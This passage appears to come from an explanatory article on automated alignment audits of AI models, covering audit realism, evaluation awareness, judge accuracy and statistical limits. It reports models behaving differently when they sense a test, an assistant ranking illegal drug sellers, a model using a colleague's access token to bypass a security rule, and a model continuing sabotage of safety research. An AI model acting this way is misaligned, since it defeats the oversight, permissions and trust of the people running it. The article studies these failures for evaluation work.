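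High-stakes scenarios can't fully explain the low rates. Ahlqvist and colleagues also had the auditor recreate 50 real coding sessions from the user's first message, so the audit and the original had the same task. With either method alone, the best win rate for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 was still below 20%. These models can evidently recognise the simulation even when the task itself doesn't reveal it.

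The method also has a built-in advantage on this measure, because the same model that picks the most realistic draft later judges the finished transcript. One researcher therefore rated how clearly targets said they were in a test, without knowing which method had produced each transcript. These ratings were lower with repeated criticism for all four targets, so the scoring alone doesn't explain the improvement.

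More realistic audits can also reveal different behaviour. In one seed, the target is the shopping assistant of an illegal drug market. In the ordinary audit, the instructions openly described the market as illegal and the user bluntly asked for drugs. Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times. In the more realistic version, the instructions read like those of a normal online shop and the user wrote like a normal customer. Sonnet 4.6 searched the listings and returned a ranked table of sellers, then stopped itself a turn later. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 refused in both versions.

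Overall, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved worse in the more realistic audits, while GPT-5.5 behaved better. Much of GPT-5.5's bad behaviour in ordinary audits had been drastic action under extreme pressure, and the realistic audits contained less pressure. The realistic audits also strayed further from the seed instructions, especially for GPT-5.5, so the two kinds of audit didn't always test the same thing.

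When the researchers used similar computing power to let the auditor continue for 235 turns instead of 30, the worst conversations were more alarming but less realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues recommend extra turns for provoking as much bad behaviour as possible, and repeated criticism when the concern is that models may behave well only in tests.

Developers can avoid some of the simulation by starting from real conversations. According to Ahlqvist and colleagues, OpenAI has had new models continue anonymised conversations with users, and found rates of evaluation awareness close to those in real use. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from public recordings of coding sessions. Starting from real sessions works best for studying everyday behaviour, since most of them contain no opportunity for serious harm. Anthropic says it has no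 reliable source of real transcripts with stakes as high as those in its audits.

The newest Claude models seem to recognise audits more often. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, for which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and had let this influence a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little idea of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because without this information readers can't tell how far to adjust the audit scores.

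Anthropic tried to measure how evaluation awareness affected Mythos 5's behaviour by weakening internal signals linked to that awareness. Weakening one signal made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. But weakening unrelated signals sometimes increased misbehaviour by a similar amount, so the experiment doesn't establish that evaluation awareness had been reducing misbehaviour.

### Scoring one dimension at a time

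Petri's default judge scores every dimension in a single call. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared it with a judge that uses the same rubric but scores one dimension per call. They took the 72 of 352 transcripts that at least one judge had flagged for evaluation awareness. One of the researchers rated 65 of these from 1 to 10 and skipped the other seven, which were in languages they couldn't assess.

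| Judge | Dimensions per call | Rank correlation with the human ratings | Average difference from the human ratings |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | One | 0.815 | −0.15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | All | 0.763 | −1.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | One | 0.701 | −0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | All | 0.490 | −2.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | One | 0.247 | −1.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | All | 0.162 | −2.80 |

The researchers tested two models both on scoring about 40 dimensions at once and on scoring one at a time, and both models did better with one at a time. Opus 5's gain in correlation was small for a sample of 65 transcripts, but its scores were also almost a full point closer to the human level. The researchers suggest that scoring so many dimensions at once dilutes the judge's attention. They switched to single-dimension judging for evaluation awareness and for how closely the auditor followed the seed, and averaged the scores of Opus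 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They kept the default judge for the overall concerning-behaviour score because that score summarises the others.

The choice of judge model mattered more than the number of dimensions. GPT-5.5 scored evaluation awareness about 2.5 points too low, and Ahlqvist and colleagues consider it unusable for this purpose. It was also one of the three judges in the Petri comparison on the Mythos 5 card. If that comparison used Petri's default judging method, its figures for evaluation awareness are probably too low.

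This is more human checking than most published audits report, but only one annotator did it, and that person could see the judges' scores and explanations, though not which model had written them. All the transcripts had already been flagged, so the comparison can't show how often all the judges miss a target's remark that it is being tested. Ahlqvist and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't compare the judges' scores for realism, concerning behaviour or adherence to the seed with human ratings.

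### What an audit can find and what it can miss

These audits are easiest to justify when they find something, because a person can then read the transcript and confirm it. In one audit, Mythos 5 needed to submit some code, but a security rule blocked the usual program. It found another employee's access token, noted that using it was "ethically questionable" and used it anyway. The judge only had to flag the transcript for someone to read, so this finding doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy.

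People couldn't search on this scale by hand. If each audit took the 24 to 36 minutes that reviewers needed for a customer-service call, reading 2,900 audits would take 1,160 to 1,740 hours for each model, and a single audit can contain dozens of conversations. Broad coverage can also make up for a mediocre judge. If a behaviour appears in 1% of 2,900 audits, a judge that misses half the cases will still flag about 15.

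Audits can easily miss rare behaviour. If only one of the 1,450 scenarios can trigger it, the two auditors provide only two chances to see it. Even if the target misbehaves both times, a judge with an independent 50% chance of missing each case will miss both a quarter of the time. If nobody thought of a scenario that would trigger the behaviour, the judge will never see it.

An audit that finds nothing should therefore be reported with an upper limit on how often the model could still misbehave. In *improving petri scheming audits with environment blueprints*, researchers gave Petri fixed descriptions of each environment because the auditor's improvised ones were inconsistent. They then audited Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 160 times for sabotage of code and found no serious case. Even with a perfect judge and a target that didn't suspect a test, that result would be compatible with a true rate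 of serious sabotage of up to about 2% in those scenarios. The real limit is higher because the judge and the simulation are imperfect, but nobody can calculate how much higher without knowing how often the audits miss sabotage.

Moving Petri to a nonprofit makes the tool more independent, but not the larger audit in Anthropic's system cards. Anthropic still chooses the scenarios, supplies the auditors and the judge, and decides what to publish. Even the outside comparison included Claude Opus 4.7 among its three judges, and Anthropic had found that this model rates transcripts more favourably when told that Claude wrote them. Research on improving the audits isn't fully independent of Anthropic either, since the company provided most of the computing power for the experiments by Ahlqvist and colleagues and employs one of the two senior authors.

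Outside testers also depend on the developer for access. For its tests of Mythos 5, UK AISI used information about the model's outputs that Anthropic doesn't make public, and the results, not all of them favourable, appeared in Anthropic's own card. When the institute gave the model a record in which it had already begun to sabotage safety research, Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Opus 4.8.
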